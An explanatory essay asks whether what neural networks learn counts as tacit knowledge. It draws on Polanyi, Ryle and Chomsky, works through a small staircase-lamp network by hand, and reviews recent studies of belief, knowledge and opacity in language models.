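# Tacit Knowledge in AI Systems: Does What a Network Has Learned, and Nobody Can Read, Count as Knowledge?

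## What is tacit knowledge, and what in a neural network can nobody read?

Tacit knowledge guides what its holder does, although the holder does not or cannot state it. Philosophers, linguists and sociologists developed the idea to describe people, such as the cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how, or the native speaker who hears that a sentence is wrong but cannot name the rule. Some writers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, which recognise faces, translate and write computer code using very large sets of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, and the engineers who run it mostly cannot read them as statements or rules. Whether the numbers hold tacit knowledge, some other kind of knowledge, or none depends partly on how the networks work and partly on what the term means.

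### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is the opposite of explicit knowledge, which its holder can state in words or symbols that others understand. Anyone who can say that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level has explicit knowledge of that fact. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to the philosophy of science, drew attention to tacit knowledge. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, which he gives in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), is that we know a person's face and can recognise it among a million, yet usually cannot tell how we do it. When asked, most people mention a few features, such as the hair and chin, in words that would also fit many strangers.

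Polanyi admitted that the remark is easier to accept than to interpret. *Tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that the remark suggests defining the tacit as whatever is not "tellable", which makes the definition depend on what counts as telling. Instructors do teach students to recognise rocks, plants and diseases, which looks like a counterexample. Polanyi replied that the instructor supplies specimens and corrections, but the student has to find by his own effort something that the instructor could not tell him, and that he cannot tell others once he knows it.

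Polanyi also cited a laboratory experiment. Around 1950 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they could not identify the syllables that preceded shocks. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960.

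Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had drawn a related distinction two decades earlier. He separated knowing that something is the case, such as that a bishop moves diagonally, from knowing how to do something, such as play chess well. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagined a clever chess player teaching a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he could think of. The stupid player could learn them all by heart and still play stupidly, because he would not see which maxim suited the position. A further maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one too. Ryle concluded that no number of known truths amounts to knowing how.

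Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the case of the "intellectualists", who think it is. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some method, that it is a way to swim. But a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn from the instructor that this is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that the swimmer grasps the same truth in a practical way that watching does not provide. Their critics find it unclear what this practical way of grasping a truth is.

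Knowing how is not the same as tacit knowledge. A swimming coach knows how to swim and can put much of that knowledge into words. Ryle rejected the suggestion that a player who has never formulated a maxim knows it "implicitly". He called this a shuffle, because it still treats skill as a store of truths, even if the truths are hidden.

### Three traditions

Polanyi used "tacit" for personal skill and judgement. He came to the subject through science, where, he argued, researchers have no rule for deciding which idea is worth pursuing. He compared a scientist's eye for a promising pattern to the perception of a medical student who has learned, after weeks of struggle, to see the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Formulas do not replace such skill. A cyclist who tips to one side must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but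 nobody learns to ride by studying this formula. Polanyi also held that even explicit knowledge depends on a tacit grasp of how to understand and apply it.

Linguists and cognitive scientists use "tacit knowledge" in a less personal sense, for rules that a mind follows without its owner being aware of them. English speakers understand at once that in "Anna thinks that Mary admires herself", "herself" means Mary, though few could state the rule. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky held that every speaker has internalised a grammar, a system of rules that assigns structures to sentences, and that speakers may be unable even in principle to become aware of it. Their reports about their own language may be wrong. The "Received View" is Robert Matthews's name for the claim that knowing a language is knowing such a system (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of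 Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*). Ryle called a similar position a shuffle. The philosopher Martin Davies later proposed conditions that a system must meet before we can credit it with an unstated rule.

In sociology, "tacit" describes knowledge that members of an expert community pass to one another by means other than their publications. Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied scientists trying to build a new type of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the journals carried very good information on how to do it, but only scientists who had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser got theirs to work. Those who relied on the articles built something that looked like a laser but didn't work. Collins has since divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and defends this division in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

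### A network small enough to work by hand

An artificial neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a photograph, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the products, and repeats the process with the sums until it produces an output. The multipliers are called *weights*, a term that here also covers the constants that some steps add or subtract. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results are called *activations*, and the network computes them afresh for each input.

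Take a staircase lamp with one switch upstairs, A, and one downstairs, B. It should be on when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down. Two intermediate units, P and Q, are enough:

- P = A + B
- Q = A + B − 1, with 0 in place of any negative result
- Lamp = (1 × P) + (−2 × Q), where 1 means on and 0 means off

With one switch up, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the lamp value is 1. With both up, P is 2 and Q is 1, so the lamp value is 2 − 2 = 0. The table gives all four settings. Its last two columns show what happens if only the weights on P and Q in the final step change.

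| A | B | P | Q | Final weights 1 and −2 | Final weights 1 and −1 | Final weights 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | | | | *on if exactly one is up* | *on if at least one is up* | *on if both are up* |

A weight has a role only in combination with the other weights. In the staircase network, for example, the weight of 1 from switch A to unit Q helps turn the lamp off when both switches are up. With final weights of 0 and 1, the same weight helps turn the lamp on in that situation, so its role can't be read from its value. Different values can also play the same role. We can multiply everything that feeds Q by ten, so that A and B enter with weights of 10 and the constant becomes −10, and then cut the final weight on Q from −2 to −0.2. Q now comes to 10 when both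 switches are up, but 10 × −0.2 is still −2, and the lamp behaves exactly as before.

Training finds such numbers by correcting errors. Suppose the final weights start at 1 and −1, and the first example is both switches up. The output is 1 and should be 0, so the error is 1. The procedure lowers each final weight by a small fraction, say a tenth, of the error times the activation which that weight multiplied:

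- weight on P: 1 − (0.1 × 1 × 2) = 0.8
- weight on Q: −1 − (0.1 × 1 × 1) = −1.1

The same example now gives (0.8 × 2) − (1.1 × 1) = 0.5, half the former error. But with one switch up, the output has fallen from the correct value of 1 to 0.8. Training on the next example partly reverses this by raising the weight on P to 0.82. Many more rounds bring the two weights close to 1 and −2. Somebody has to supply the right answer for each setting, but doesn't have to enter the rule "exactly one switch". Real training uses a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights of every layer together, using calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

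An *expert system*, the older kind of artificial intelligence program, would do the same job with a rule that a programmer wrote: if exactly one switch is up, turn the lamp on. A medical expert system contains many such if-then rules, which its builders take from specialists and textbooks. A programmer can find the rule responsible for a diagnosis, read it, delete it and predict much of what will change.

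The staircase network is readable too, with some patience. P counts the raised switches, and Q turns on only when both are up. This kind of reading mostly fails for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which have billions of weights. An engineer with access can print out every weight and activation but usually cannot say which fact or rule a given set of them amounts to. Philosophers call such a system *opaque*, meaning that a given observer cannot follow or interpret its workings. Opacity is therefore relative to an observer, and it differs from a system's inability to state what it has learned. The lamp's expert system cannot state anything, yet its programmer can read its rule at a glance, whereas a chatbot can print a correct rule of grammar that nobody can find in its weights.

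*Interpretability* research studies what a network's weights and activations represent and do. Two of its tools work on the staircase lamp. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read information off the activations. Here it could learn to report "both switches up" whenever Q is above 0.5. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to weights or activations, made to see what they cause. Holding Q at 0 while both switches are up raises the lamp value from 0 to 2. A probe can show that information is present, while an intervention can show whether the output depends on it. If the final weight on Q were 0, the probe would succeed just as well, but changing Q would not affect the output.

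### From Polanyi's paradox to the present question

Tacit knowledge was an obstacle for programmers long before anyone credited machines with it. A programmer who writes rules has to specify each step, which is impossible when people cannot explain how they do the task. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper on employment. He used it to explain why computers had taken over so much routine work, for which clear instructions exist, but less of the work that requires common sense, flexibility and judgement.

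Learning from examples let computers take on tasks that people cannot spell out. In a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote that the field had moved from getting computers to do tasks that people can spell out to getting them to learn tasks of which people have only tacit knowledge. This helps to explain why artificial intelligence developed in nearly the reverse order to a child. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they reason well, whereas computers played chess and ran expert systems long before they could see. Machine perception advanced rapidly once the internet had made labelled pictures, recordings and text plentiful.

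Kambhampati thought that the solution had gone too far, and called the result "Polanyi's revenge". Researchers had trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple and well known. He had also heard anecdotes about companies turning their written operating procedures into data so that a network could learn the procedures from it. He traced much of the trouble with interpreting such systems to this habit of learning from data what people could already state, since there is little reason to expect a machine that forms its own representations from raw data to form ones that people can follow. His complaint that learning systems don't accept explicit advice is dated, because he was writing before chatbots that take instructions in ordinary language came into wide use, but his point about representations does not depend on that complaint.

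The column also begins with tasks of which *people* have tacit knowledge, and later describes machines as learning things "as tacit knowledge". Many discussions make the same shift, but the second claim does not follow from the first. A pocket calculator multiplies without knowing what its user knows about multiplication, and a network might likewise recognise faces as well as people do without having the knowledge that people have of faces. The network has tacit knowledge only if what it has learned is knowledge and that knowledge is tacit.

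That leaves three possible verdicts. First, a network may have tacit knowledge. A face-recognition network, for example, may know something about faces that guides its outputs but that it cannot state. Second, a network may have knowledge that is not tacit. Someone who takes this view can point out that engineers' inability to read the weights is no evidence about what the system can state, and that a language model states much of what it has learned. Third, a network may have no knowledge at all. On this view, its weights yield correct answers, as a good thermometer yields correct temperatures, but it lacks something that knowledge requires, perhaps belief or a grasp of reasons. Different verdicts could apply to a chess program's ability to evaluate a position and a chatbot's answer that Paris is the capital of France.

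## Does what a network has learned count as knowledge at all?

Philosophers usually place three conditions on knowing that something is the case. The claim must be true, the knower must believe it, and she must have some justification for believing it, which rules out lucky guesses. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that these conditions are not enough. In a standard example, a man sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet he is right only by luck. Philosophers have since tried to strengthen the justification condition, replace it, or do without it.

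A language model that gives "Paris" as the capital of France meets the truth condition for knowledge, since the answer is true no matter what produced it. The belief and justification conditions are harder to apply, because philosophers disagree about what a network would have to be like to believe something, and it isn't clear what its reasons would be.

### Paris under five definitions

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions that researchers can check in a language model. Their worked example is the claim that platypuses are mammals, but the same checks apply to a claim about Paris.

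Crispin Sartwell gives the shortest definition, that knowledge is true belief, but he sets strict conditions for belief. A guess doesn't count, and a belief must be connected to other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues therefore say that to know Paris is the capital of France, a model must do more than be more confident in "Paris" than in "Lyon" or "Marseille". It must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. A tester would ask for the capital, then ask whether France has a capital, whether a visitor to Lyon is in the French capital, and so on. A single confident "yes" to the question about Lyon would make the model fail.

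Hardly anyone could pass a strict version of this test. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model from Meta, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded from these answers that the model does not know, in Sartwell's sense, that platypuses are mammals. But many people would give the same three answers, meaning the last as a rule with exceptions. And nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. Mathematicians, for example, can accept a set of axioms without yet believing every theorem that follows from them.

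J. L. Austin's definition, as Fierro and colleagues restate it, is less strict. The belief has to support correct predictions only about relevant matters, and only most of the time. A tester might pick questions that matter to a traveller, such as which city to fly to for a meeting at the French foreign ministry, and accept a few mistakes. Llama-3 passes the platypus test under this definition, because the belief that mammals do not lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals.

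Justified true belief adds a requirement about where the belief came from. A tester could look for a training document that plainly states that Paris is the capital of France, or for reasoning whose steps check out. Fierro and colleagues counted Llama-3 as knowing that platypuses are mammals because it correctly explained why, step by step. But they require the model, or its inference, to be "partially interpretable", so researchers could turn a model's belief into knowledge by getting better at tracing training data, without changing the model. This is odd, because a pupil can know her capitals before her teacher finds out which atlas she used.

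Linda Zagzebski holds that a knower reaches the truth by an act of intellectual virtue, which means roughly that she aims at the truth and gets there because of that aim. The version for language models requires that nothing except truthfulness caused the belief. Fierro and colleagues admit that how to test this is an open question. One option is to trace the answer "Paris" to reliable documents and use a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones. Another, which they cite as a step in the right direction, is to screen out guesses. For example, a tester could delete "France" from the question about its capital. A model that still answers "Paris" may just be naming a famous capital.

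Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and cannot be broken down into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to language models by saying that a model knows a claim if the claim is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank is everything the model outputs, then the model "knows" every falsehood it produces, which Williamson would reject because he thinks only truths can be known. If the bank is a separate component of the network, a tester has to find it first, and Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had. They recommend using the other definitions.

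### What philosophers and computer scientists answered

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 volunteers which definition they accept, recruiting them through mailing lists, research groups and contacts at other universities. Half described themselves as philosophers, 36% as computer scientists, and the rest as both or neither. Each rated statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

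Zagzebski's definition had the most support, with 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists choosing 4 or 5. Justified true belief came next, at 47% and 57%. The groups disagreed about knowledge as mere true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. Most of both groups rejected the knowledge bank (84% of philosophers, 57% of computer scientists). Austin's definition, which comes closest to how researchers test models, had little support. 60% of philosophers rejected it, while computer scientists were split, with 36% against and 31% for.

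The survey then turned to machines and other non-humans:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Can non-human entities know? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

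Few philosophers, then, object to the idea that something non-human could have knowledge. But the question was deliberately vague, and respondents may have been thinking of animals such as dogs. Most of them denied that the language models of 2024 knew anything.

The figures are rough. The survey included only 38 computer scientists, so one person's answer changes a percentage by almost three points, and people who volunteer for a survey on this subject may not be typical of their profession. The wording of the definitions also mattered. Fierro and colleagues kept the survey short by not explaining that Sartwell's definition requires believing whatever follows from a belief, and they suspect that the word "useful" put some people off Austin's definition.

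### Prediction, reasons and concepts

People who deny that language models know anything often start from training, which adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. On this view, when a model answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, it is estimating which word tends to follow such a question, not making a claim about France. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses what a process selects for with how the things it produces succeed. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet people track the truth about some things. A network might likewise predict text about France well partly because it tracks what is true of France. This reply answers a bad argument against belief, but it does not show that any network has beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein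 claim only that truth-tracking is a live hypothesis.

Yildirim and Paul credit language models with a limited, "instrumental" kind of knowledge. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that talk of knowledge treats language models as agents, when they are models. A map of France shows which city is the capital, but only the person reading it knows. The critics also consider such talk "misguided and downright dangerous", according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), because it leads people to misjudge the technology's limits. That is a reason to be careful with the word "knowledge", whether or not some models know things. The comparison with a map fits less well when software lets a language model act on its outputs, for example by booking a train, since a map cannot act.

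Justification raises a separate difficulty. On one traditional view, a knower must be able to give reasons for her beliefs, listen to objections, and withdraw a claim if the objections are good. Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, concludes that justified true belief does not straightforwardly apply to networks, because both belief and justification traditionally presuppose a believer with a point of view among reasons. A chatbot will give reasons when asked, but those reasons can be sensible without describing what led to the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work showing that it is easy to justify a model's decisions in ways that do not match its workings. Llama-3's account of the platypus may be an example.

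Paris is an awkward example for this objection, though, because most adults don't remember how they learned that it is the capital of France. If asked for a reason, they might say little more than that everyone knows it. If they still know it, then knowledge doesn't require being able to give one's original grounds. But we do expect people to respond sensibly to new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models did well when the evidence they were given was true, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. They also became less confident and less accurate when the evidence was irrelevant. If a person became less sure about Paris after hearing an unrelated remark about the weather, we would wonder how well she knew it.

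Budding (2025) notes in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that knowing the capital of France also seems to require some concept of France and of a capital. A parrot that has learned to squawk "Paris" after "capital of France" has neither concept. A language model, by contrast, can explain what capitals are for and name countries that have moved theirs. Whether this amounts to having the concepts depends on whether a concept requires contact with what the words refer to, or only the right connections to other concepts. If contact is required, more text will not give a model these concepts, however well it handles the text.

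### Knowing without reasons

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons. Part of its appeal is that it explains how animals and small children can know things. A dog knows where its food is, and a one-year-old knows which cloth her toy is under, though neither could justify the belief.

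Animals and infants show that a knower need not have reasons, but they do not show that reliability is enough for knowledge. A dog sees and smells, goes to its bowl when hungry, and looks elsewhere if the bowl is empty, so people readily credit it with a belief about the food. A thermometer is also reliable, but most people would say that it believes nothing. Even a reliabilist therefore has to show that a language model has beliefs before claiming that reliability makes any of them knowledge.

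Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp is a hard case for reliabilism. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these beliefs and has never checked them. Lehrer thought it obvious that Truetemp does not know the temperature, although the process is perfectly reliable. A language model resembles Truetemp in that engineers gave it reliable responses by a procedure it had no part in. Reliabilists can accept that Truetemp knows the temperature, or they can add a condition, for instance that the believer has no reason to distrust the process. Truetemp arguably has such a reason. Thalmann adds a more practical condition. On an externalist reading, which does not require the believer to have access to the justification, he counts a network's outputs as warranted only where people surround the network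 with robust checks. He takes the main knower to be the practice that trains and corrects the network.

The objection that a model produces its errors in the same way as its truths is best understood as a dispute about reliability. A model can name the capital of France correctly and then invent a scientific article, both by predicting the next word. But the process that produced "Paris" can also be described as naming the capitals of large countries, at which current models almost never fail, or as answering geography questions, which is somewhat less reliable. Reliabilism can't be used to judge whether the answer is knowledge until someone decides which process counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises for people too. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is both using her eyes and recognising a face at thirty metres in poor light, and these processes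 have different success rates.

"In the same way" is the broadest description of how the truths and the errors come about, and what happens inside the network might support a narrower one. Fierro and colleagues cite research on how models recall facts, as opposed to guessing, and evidence that the two can be told apart in some models. The objection fails for "Paris" if that answer comes from recall and the invented article comes from something more like guessing, but it is much stronger if one mechanism produces both.

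Robert Nozick proposed a different test that also ignores reasons, which is that the believer would not have held the belief if it had been false. A model's answer that Paris is the capital of France seems to pass. If France had moved its capital to Lyon decades ago, the model's training text would have been different, and so, very probably, would its answer. A model can fail the test when a fact has changed recently. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. A model whose training data ended between those changes, and which cannot search the web, will still answer "Nur-Sultan", as would a person who stopped following the news in 2021.

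### One belief behind many answers?

Some philosophers explain belief by what the believer tends to do. On a dispositional account, someone believes that Paris is the capital of France if she is disposed to say so when the subject comes up, to go there if she wants to see the capital, to be surprised if a friend denies it, and so on. This account doesn't require a sentence written in her brain. A related view, interpretationism, holds that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

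The obvious problem for such accounts is that a model may give different answers when the wording changes. Fierro and colleagues mention that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Such a model is disposed to give both answers. One might say that it half believes Berlin is the capital, like a person who gives the right answer in a quiz but drives to the wrong city. Or one might say that it has no belief here, only two habits with words. If most of a model's answers changed with the wording like this, the second description would be better.

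Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how often they do. They gave each of several models 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in a game of hidden roles was the "werewolf", or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For every case they used 16 separate prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For yes-or-no decisions, the equation is

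log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of the belief

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own α and β, and β is always positive, so a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when the log-odds of its belief equals −α/β.

Smolin and Wilder tested each model by inferring the number from some of its answers and using that number to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

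They also varied the wording while keeping the decision the same. One prompt offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. This bet breaks even when the probability of disease is one third, because (2 × 1/3) − (1 × 2/3) = 0. Another prompt instructed the model to act whenever the probability was above 33.3%, and in a third, missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three call for action above the same probability. The strongest models came close to doing this, whereas weaker ones shifted with the wording and often needed more confidence before they would bet. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly found that larger models passed more of its checks for consistency between answers to related questions. The Berlin-and-Hamburg problem is therefore real, but it shrinks as models improve.

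As Smolin and Wilder grant, a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models believe anything. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and the dispute over belief looks like an example. Such results should largely satisfy an interpretationist, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks that belief requires an agent with a life of its own.

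These judgements also differ from a stored fact. The model learned "Paris" in training, but it forms its opinion about a patient from the details in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder found that the reasoning a model writes before answering can also change its opinion. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights were the same throughout, so that part of the belief, if it is a belief, belongs to a particular run and is not something the network has learned.

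Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and prefer to look at its activations. They propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for counting an internal state as belief-like. The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to be right, coherent across logically related sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output.

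Their own earlier experiments show how easily a probe can fail. Other researchers had trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones. This counts against the probes more than against the models, which might represent truth in some other way. But a probe's success at classifying statements as true from a model's activations doesn't show that it has found a belief.

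### Facts, grammar and isolated states

Philosophers were arguing about which internal states count as beliefs well before language models existed, mostly with grammar in mind. In 1978, Stephen Stich introduced the term *subdoxastic state* for a state that carries information and affects behaviour but falls short of belief. Unlike beliefs, such states are not consciously accessible, and they hardly interact with a person's beliefs in reasoning. For example, a linguist might believe that if English has a certain rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, while the part of her mind that processes language actually uses that rule. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because she cannot combine the stored rule with her belief in reasoning. If she had read about the rule in a journal and believed it, she would have drawn the conclusion at once.

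Gareth Evans made a similar point about action. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous can use the belief for many purposes. He might avoid the substance, lock it away from his children or put it in an enemy's soup, depending on what he wants and what else he believes. A rat that has been ill after eating a certain food just avoids it. Evans thought a speaker's tacit grasp of grammar was more like the rat's state, because it serves only to produce and understand sentences.

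If Stich and Evans are right, it is doubtful whether "tacit knowledge" of grammar is knowledge at all. Budding, citing Martin Davies's 2015 overview, reports that the word "knowledge" is still controversial here. One reason is that such states are used only narrowly and their owner is unaware of them, which makes them poor candidates for beliefs. The other is that a speaker may follow a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to specify it. Budding sets the dispute aside and keeps the word because Davies and later writers use it, and because such states help explain what a system does.

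Facts stored in a language model do not look as isolated as that. The same model can use the fact about Paris to answer a quiz question, correct an essay and plan a route, which is the sort of flexibility Evans had in mind. Budding describes experiments by Meng and colleagues, who altered the weights a model used to locate the Eiffel Tower so that it placed the tower in a different city. The change also affected the model's responses to differently worded prompts, which suggests that it draws on one stored association for all of them. Rewording is a modest test, and Fierro and colleagues cite a more demanding one. If someone edits a model so that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, the model should also change his league and the country where he lives.

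Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how a model's beliefs hold up next to one another. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be the more fragile of the two. Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort statements into those that the model believes, those that it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgement. For each belief *P*, they took every other statement *x* that the model did not disbelieve, gave the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*", and used a probe to estimate how probable *P* still was. The stability of the belief is a simple fraction:

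stability of *P* = (number of statements *x* that leave *P* above the threshold for belief) ÷ (number of all such statements *x*)

Across 12 models, the typical stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are and 0.71 for beliefs about which drugs treat which conditions. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability, so stability was not just a matter of confidence. Dies and colleagues also compared beliefs of equal probability by repeatedly challenging the model in conversation, and the less stable beliefs shifted more in 83% of the combinations of model and subject.

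Unlike a speaker's grammar, which does not change when someone argues with her, these states give way, so they are not sealed off in Stich's sense. But a state can be open to influence without taking part in reasoning. If "Given that Oslo is in Sweden" lowers the probability a model assigns to Oslo being in Norway, the two claims are interacting as beliefs should. If an unrelated claim about a city in Peru also lowers it, the cause is interference. The stability score does not distinguish between these cases. Donald Davidson argued that states that fail to cohere with one another are not beliefs. By his standard and Evans's, there is a fair case that a capable model believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the case is weaker for facts the model can produce only in certain wordings.

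The same network may contain states that are much more like a speaker's grammar. A state that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the model's output may do only that, and need not be connected to the textbook rule the model can recite. Stich and Evans would not call such a state a belief. Anyone who wants to call it knowledge needs an account of knowledge that does not require belief.

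## Is knowledge tacit because its makers cannot read it?

A state in a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects is a natural candidate for tacit knowledge, if it is knowledge at all. People might call it tacit because the model cannot report what makes it produce "are" rather than "is", or because its engineers cannot find the rule among billions of weights. Either reason can be true without the other.

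The table gives an example of each combination. "Reading" knowledge here means finding out what someone or something knows by examining its workings, without asking.

| | Others can read it | Others cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| The holder can state it | A medical expert system that displays the rule behind each diagnosis | A woman who remembers her childhood telephone number |
| The holder cannot state it | The staircase lamp network, which computes "exactly one switch is up" | A network that recognises faces |

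If tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder cannot state, only the rows matter, because the columns concern opacity. Nobody can find the digits of the telephone number by examining the woman's brain, so if unreadability made knowledge tacit, her number would be tacit knowledge even while she was saying it aloud, and so would nearly everything else that anyone knows.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and he suspects that she diagnosed him because of them. Mary may be unaware of the bias, in which case she can't confirm or deny it, and nobody can settle the question by looking inside her head. If she had already noticed the pattern, she could tell Eric about it, although her brain would be just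 as hard to read.

It is easy to confuse what a network can't state with what its makers can't read when the network only classifies pictures, because such a network can't state anything and its makers mostly can't read it either. The difference is clearer in a chatbot, which can recite rules that nobody can find in its weights.

### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its weights. A doctor might similarly explain a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

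Writers have blamed opacity on five properties of modern networks. To test each one, Søgaard took simple models that people can follow and asked whether adding that property alone would make them opaque.

| Property | What it means | Inference-opaque? | Training-opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It computes with quantities that vary smoothly, not with separate symbols | No | No |
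| Nonlinearity | It does more than add up weighted inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its internal quantities have no meaning that a designer gave them | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, and their order affects the result | No | Yes |

Nonlinearity, for example, fails the test because a short list of if-then questions can be nonlinear and still easy to follow. One of Søgaard's examples puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and blue cylinders and red boxes in the other, which is the same logic as the staircase lamp.

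Size makes a difference because people can keep only a few things in mind. In a short film review, four favourable words may outweigh two unfavourable ones, and anyone can see why a program calls the review positive. In a longer review, more words matter than anyone can keep in mind, although each word's contribution is as simple as before. Size alone may not make a system hard to understand, though. A telephone directory with a million entries is easy to use because each query depends on only one entry, whereas every output of a large network depends on huge numbers of weights. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, gives the example of a poem written by a chatbot, in which each word depends on the whole request, the words already written, a little randomness, and the millions or billions of numbers in the network.

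Training-opacity can affect even a tiny network. Someone who sees the staircase lamp's final weights of 1 and −2 can follow how it works, but cannot tell which examples corrected which weight, or in what order. A complete record of training would in principle show this, but could be too long to follow in practice. Søgaard estimates that a history of *m* batches and *n* weights involves at least *m* × *n*² interactions, which is 10¹⁸ for a million of each.

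How a network got its weights does not affect how hard they are to understand. Training starts from random weights, and by an enormous fluke a network's starting weights could exactly match those another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had learned nothing. Many philosophers would deny that the untrained network knows anything, so the origin of the weights may still matter to whether a network has knowledge.

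Søgaard admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, though he found no small model that experts cannot follow. But both of his definitions concern the limits of human experts, because they refer to what experts can say on inspection and not to what the network can say.

### Is there anything left to understand?

Nothing in a network is hidden the way the inside of Mary's head is. *Interpreting opacity*, a talk for AI3SD, a British research network on AI in science, calls it puzzling that leading designers describe these systems as opaque, when we know everything that goes on inside them and usually know what data and methods their makers used.

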